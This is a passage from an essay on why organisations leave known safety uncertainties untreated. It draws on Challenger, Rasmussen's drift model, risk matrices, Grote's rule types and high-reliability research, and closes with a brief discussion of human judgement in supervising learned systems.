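1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times the original depth, although no single decision went more than 20% beyond experience.

The evidence was also easy to misread. One of the engineers' repairs, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, was a heat-resistant putty. Damage did not appear on every flight, so an undamaged flight after a repair seemed to confirm that the repair had worked. If damage appears on three flights in ten whatever the engineers do, even a useless repair will seem to have worked on the next flight 70% of the time. Some damage was so unusual that engineers did not expect to see it again, while other damage became so common that they took it as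 a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

Safe landings reinforced this belief, but the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last flight. With 95% confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only loss rates above about 12% per flight.

Vaughan adds that NASA depended on Congress for its yearly funding and had a schedule to keep. It stopped flying to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan also describes a "structural secrecy" in which the people who could have intervened relied on the project engineers for information. NASA's four-level pre-launch review encouraged challenges, but each level built on the analysis from the one below and ended up confirming it.

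Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. Gudela Grote's *Risk management from an organizational psychology perspective* (2011) cites a study by Feldman that attributes this to NASA's trust in numbers. The engineers could not prove with figures that the flight was unsafe, so managers could claim it was safe. Under a "cannot rule out" rule like OpenAI's, the managers would have had to show that the flight was safe.

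The board that investigated Columbia found the same pattern Vaughan had described in her 1996 book on Challenger. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because she worked on the board's staff.

### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Vaughan mainly explains how people's beliefs about a risk change. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concentrates on what changes their behaviour. In his model, people work within three boundaries: the points at which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, and the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the bankruptcy boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both movements bring it closer to the safety boundary.

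People also vary their methods from day to day, and this variation can hide a steady trend. Suppose the drivers of the airline's loading trucks start braking 20 metres from an aircraft. Each month this distance changes at random by about half a metre, and pressure to load faster shortens it by another 0.1 metres. After one month, the random change is five times as large as the effect of the pressure. But random changes partly cancel out. After 100 months they typically add up to

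0.5 × √100 = 5 metres

while the pressure has shortened the distance by 10 metres.

Defence in depth can make drift harder to notice, because removing one layer usually has no immediate effect. Suppose a plant has two independent layers of protection against a hazard that arises once a year, and each layer fails one time in 100. If a manager removes one layer, the plant still has a 99% chance of avoiding an accident in the first year, even though the risk has risen a hundredfold.

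One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had all made decisions that suited their own work, and none could easily see how those decisions combined. Rasmussen took such examples from investigations and court reports, which leave out companies that drifted without an accident or did not drift at all. His diagram of the boundaries also has no scale, so a manager cannot use it to measure how close an operation is to a boundary.

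### Safety on paper

A company can put a lot of effort into safety and still leave a known uncertainty alone. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", the activities meant to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but companies often do it for other reasons. The critical blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists their four types:

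- **Social:** affirming that the organisation values and achieves safety
- **Demonstrated:** proving safety to outsiders
- **Administrative:** setting rules and following them
- **Physical:** changing the workplace

The division is useful for known uncertainties because only physical safety work changes the hazard directly, despite the post's objection that safety is really about helping people deal with risk.

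*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Two of the three researchers had proposed the theory, so a study by others would be a better test.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, reviewed similar evidence from many industries. They note that in 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP complained of having "too many risk processes". They also cite a Finnish study covering 1977 to 1991, in which construction sites that reported fewer incidents had more deaths, with a correlation of −0.82. This is a good reason to distrust a low incident count, but it does not mean that preventing minor accidents causes fatal ones,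 because badly run sites may report fewer of their incidents.

Rae and Provan's argument also applies to the working test for formal treatment, since a company can pass that test on paper alone. An outsider applying the test should therefore ask for an occasion when conditions met the criterion and somebody took the action.

### How a risk matrix can bury a severe hazard

A hazard can also lose attention because of how a company ranks its risks. Palm, Moen and Braut (2020) point out in *Risk analyses in the intersection between patient and workplace safety* that rare events get a low combined score for probability and consequence, so they stay out of the risk matrix's "red area" and often don't get managers' attention.

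Suppose the airline scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A likelihood of 5 means at least once a year, and each step down is ten times rarer, so 1 means less than once in 1,000 years.

| | Staff cut their hands on a cargo door | Unnoticed truck damage causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frequency | 20 times a year | Once in 10,000 years |
| Basis for the estimate | Three years of first-aid records | A guess that staff notice nearly all damage |
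| Plausible range | 15 to 25 times a year | Once in a million years to once in 50 |
| Likelihood × severity | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The airline would buy gloves before it checked how well its staff spot damage. The gloves may be worth buying, but the severity scores make a crash only two and a half times as bad as a cut hand. The likelihood score for the crash also depends on a guess. If the true frequency were once in 50 years, the crash would score 3 for likelihood and 15 in total, which would rank it first.

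An analyst might think there is a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance that the original estimate is right. The average frequency is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002 a year

or about once in 480 years. The likelihood score rises to 2, and the two hazards tie at 10. To settle the ranking, the airline could stage some damage and count how often staff find it. Another year of first-aid records would tell it almost nothing new.

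Palm and colleagues tried another method at two Norwegian university hospitals whose managers had used risk matrices for several years. They asked small groups of porters and sterile-supply workers to describe, in about an hour, where their work could go wrong. The workers named many dangers missing from earlier analyses and procedures. For example, porters did not always receive the clinical information they would need in an emergency. However, the study cannot show that the matrices caused the omissions, because the workers might have named the same dangers if they had filled in a matrix themselves.

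### Telling the explanations apart

Any of these explanations is easy to apply after an accident. Dekker and Pitzer point out that people also depart from written procedures when nothing goes wrong. If people broke a rule before 80% of accidents, but also during 80% of uneventful shifts, rule-breaking does not explain the accidents. A fair test would need records from organisations that have not had an accident, and it should be possible for each explanation to fail it.

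| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | People accept more damage after each success and stop seeing it as a deviation | The limit stays fixed through many successes, or private records show that people thought the risk unacceptable all along |
| Drift | Under pressure, most changes save money or effort, and several protections weaken together | Changes towards caution are just as common, or margins hold for years despite cost cuts |
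| Safety work | Paperwork increases while equipment and tasks stay the same | Most recorded hazards lead to changes in the work |
| Risk matrices | Rare, severe hazards get less follow-up in companies that rank risks by score | Such hazards get as much follow-up as in companies that use other methods |

None of the explanations fits every earlier case. Normalisation fits Boeing's pilot-reaction finding fairly well, because the engineers repeated it almost unchanged while the project continued. It does not fit TEPCO's tsunami estimate, which was a new result that went to a senior manager within months. A risk matrix did not hide that estimate either. Rasmussen's explanation fits it only partly, because waiting was cheaper than protecting the plant, but one decision to wait is not a gradual drift. Equinor's installation of Novos on rig after rig is closer to the drift he describes. Rae and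 Provan's theory fits the Norwegian interviews, in which analysts mostly reported more written description of uncertainty but little change in their methods.

### The case for leaving it to judgement

Rasmussen thought it impossible to have a rule for every known uncertainty. The person who writes an instruction usually considers one task at a time and cannot foresee all the conditions in which people will carry it out. Workers do several tasks at once and have to adjust. Nobody follows all the rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working to rule". Researchers have found that operators modify instructions even in nuclear power plants, often for sensible reasons.

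Dekker and Pitzer go further and cite cases in which strict compliance led to deaths. They argue that safety depends on people who can judge when a procedure fits. A rule may also be wrong from the start. In the introduction to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), Le Coze describes a train fire at Meudon, France, that killed 55 passengers in 1842. Many could not escape because a staff member had locked the doors after departure, as the rule required. The railway changed the rule only after the fire.

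Even a good rule can narrow people's attention. If drivers must use a guide when visibility falls below 400 metres, they may think less about low sun on a clear day. Formal treatment also takes time. If 200 engineers each raised one doubt a week and each doubt took two hours to assess, the company would need ten full-time people to assess them. Those people might do more good by investigating a few serious doubts properly.

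These are strong arguments against writing a rule for everything. But judgement that nobody writes down is hard to pass on, and the standards of the people exercising it may have drifted. Le Coze also points out that countries with stricter safety laws and better enforcement have made workplaces safer. The practical problem is deciding which uncertainties need a fixed rule and which need a capable person's judgement.

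### Three ways to handle uncertainty

Grote proposes three options for that decision. An organisation can reduce an uncertainty, for example by testing the truck's sensor or standardising a procedure. It can maintain, or absorb, the uncertainty by giving the people on the spot the skills and freedom to cope. Or it can increase the uncertainty by trying new methods and encouraging people to question a settled plan.

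The last option, increasing uncertainty, does not have to make a hazardous industry more dangerous. An engineer who asks what happens if a sensor fails makes colleagues less certain and may make the aircraft safer. An unfamiliar training exercise may make a crew that has done the same job 1,000 times more alert. Grote wants experts, decision-makers and the people affected to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of all three options, because organisations usually try to reduce uncertainty first.

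In a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book, she applies this idea to rules. The more uncertain the situation, the less a rule should dictate the action itself. The examples below are for the loading truck.

| Uncertainty about the right action | Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Action rule | Below 400 metres' visibility, a guide walks ahead |
| Limited | Action rule with some freedom | In better visibility, the driver may ask for a guide if needed |
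| Several actions could be right | Process rule | If the display and the driver's own view disagree, the driver stops and consults the guide before choosing what to do |
| Large, and hard to reduce beforehand | Goal rule | Protecting the aircraft takes priority over leaving on time |

Grote wants the people who must follow the rules to help write them, because people accept limits more willingly if they helped set them. She also advises organisations to collect cases where breaking a rule turned out well. Organisations usually know little about these cases, because they don't track successful recoveries systematically.

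Her chapter is a proposal and presents no evidence that flexible rules reduce accidents, but it does suggest that judgement and formal treatment are compatible. The process rule in the table has a criterion (the disagreement) and an action (stop and consult). If the airline also makes the shift supervisor responsible for the rule and reviews the stops every month, the rule passes the working test, even though the driver and guide still decide what to do next.

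### High-reliability organisations

The best-known evidence for disciplined judgement comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s, researchers studied a nuclear power plant, the US air traffic control network and US Navy aircraft carriers to find out how they avoided serious accidents under pressure. According to *Responding to project uncertainty*, by Saunders, Gale and Sherry, these organisations all gave safety a high priority, kept spare people and equipment, and encouraged learning and openness. They had a strong hierarchy but let people lower down make decisions, and their members worried constantly about what might fail.

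The main opposing theory, Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Spare equipment can increase the risk by adding complexity. Critics also ask how anyone can recognise a high-reliability organisation before looking at its safety record. If researchers study only organisations with few accidents, they cannot tell whether less reliable organisations have the same habits.

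### Forty-seven accounts from nine projects

Saunders and colleagues looked for these habits in large projects. In 2014, they interviewed 30 people from five civil nuclear and four civil aerospace projects, nearly all in the UK, with budgets from about £35 million to £14 billion. Without mentioning high-reliability theory, they asked each person to describe uncertainties that had arisen. They compared the 47 accounts, 24 from nuclear and 23 from aerospace, with a list of practices the theory predicts.

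They found many of those practices in both industries, including learning from earlier projects and turning to technical experts. Nuclear staff were more likely to discuss openly what they did not know and to name events that must never happen. At one reactor, tests in the graphite core revealed more weight loss than expected. The team had to write an emergency safety case, because the limits in the existing one would otherwise have required the reactor to shut down.

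Aerospace teams were more flexible but sometimes slower to recognise a problem. One team found debris in a development engine and blamed the manufacturing process. It later found a cracked component in another engine and called that a manufacturing defect. A team member said they had "never really connected" the two findings. In another case, a manager did notice an uncertainty and wanted to start work on a backup solution before a software test was complete. His plan was sensible, but the solution lay outside his subsystem, he had no authority to carry it out, and nobody in the other departments was working on it.

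The researchers describe the good practices as fragile because they often depended on determined individuals. The largest projects last ten years or more. If a manager has a 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance that the same person is still there after ten years is only

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. A written process rule could keep the practice alive after that person leaves.

The study relies on people's memories of their own work, and nuclear staff may have been less willing to admit mistakes because their industry values secrecy and control. None of the projects was complete, so the researchers could not test whether the practices led to better results. They note that some nuclear projects appear very safe but run late and over budget. The study is better evidence that experienced people use judgement to manage uncertainty than that their judgement prevents accidents.

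### Can people supervising learned systems use judgement?

An uncertainty can reasonably stay entirely informal if mistakes do little harm and people quickly see the results. A loading crew, for example, can work out the best order for the suitcases without assigning the question to anyone or setting a review date. When a mistake could cause a major accident, the people who exercise judgement need time, competence and the authority to stop work.

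The time available to respond varied greatly across the earlier cases. The 737 MAX pilots had seconds, and a driller who hears a kick alarm may have minutes. Waymo's remote assistant was answering a query from a car that had already stopped, and OpenAI's on-call staff had days after the first alert in June. More time would probably not have been enough in the last two cases, because the assistant misjudged the bus and the on-call staff apparently did not know what another team had seen in May.

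Competence is harder to build for a learned system than for a truck or a well. Rasmussen recommended making the boundaries of safe operation visible and letting people practise near them. An operator cannot see where a neural network stops being reliable, and retraining may move that boundary. Suppose an operator checks 200 outputs a shift, works 20 shifts a month, and supervises a model that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs. The operator will meet about

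200 × 20 × 0.001 = 4

errors a month, and will learn from them only by recognising them as errors. If the supplier retrains the model every month, that is four examples per version. Experienced operators may therefore know a great deal about the process and little about how the current model fails. They are better placed to judge a strange pressure reading than to decide whether the model deserves their trust today. A company can help by testing them with deliberate errors from each new version, which is a safe way to increase uncertainty in Grote's sense.

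Authority is the easiest of the three to provide. A company can state in writing that a driller may switch off the alarm system or that an engineer may stop a test, and that neither will suffer for a false alarm. But written permission has little effect if line managers' objectives take priority in practice, as Provan and colleagues found they did over safety professionals' advice. The company should check how often people have used their authority. If nobody has stopped anything in a year, the system may be working very well, or people may not believe they are allowed to stop anything.

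OpenAI's 30-minute rule is close to what Grote calls a process rule, because it leaves the judgement to staff but expects them to pause if they are still unsure after 30 minutes. It can work because a training run, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually be paused.
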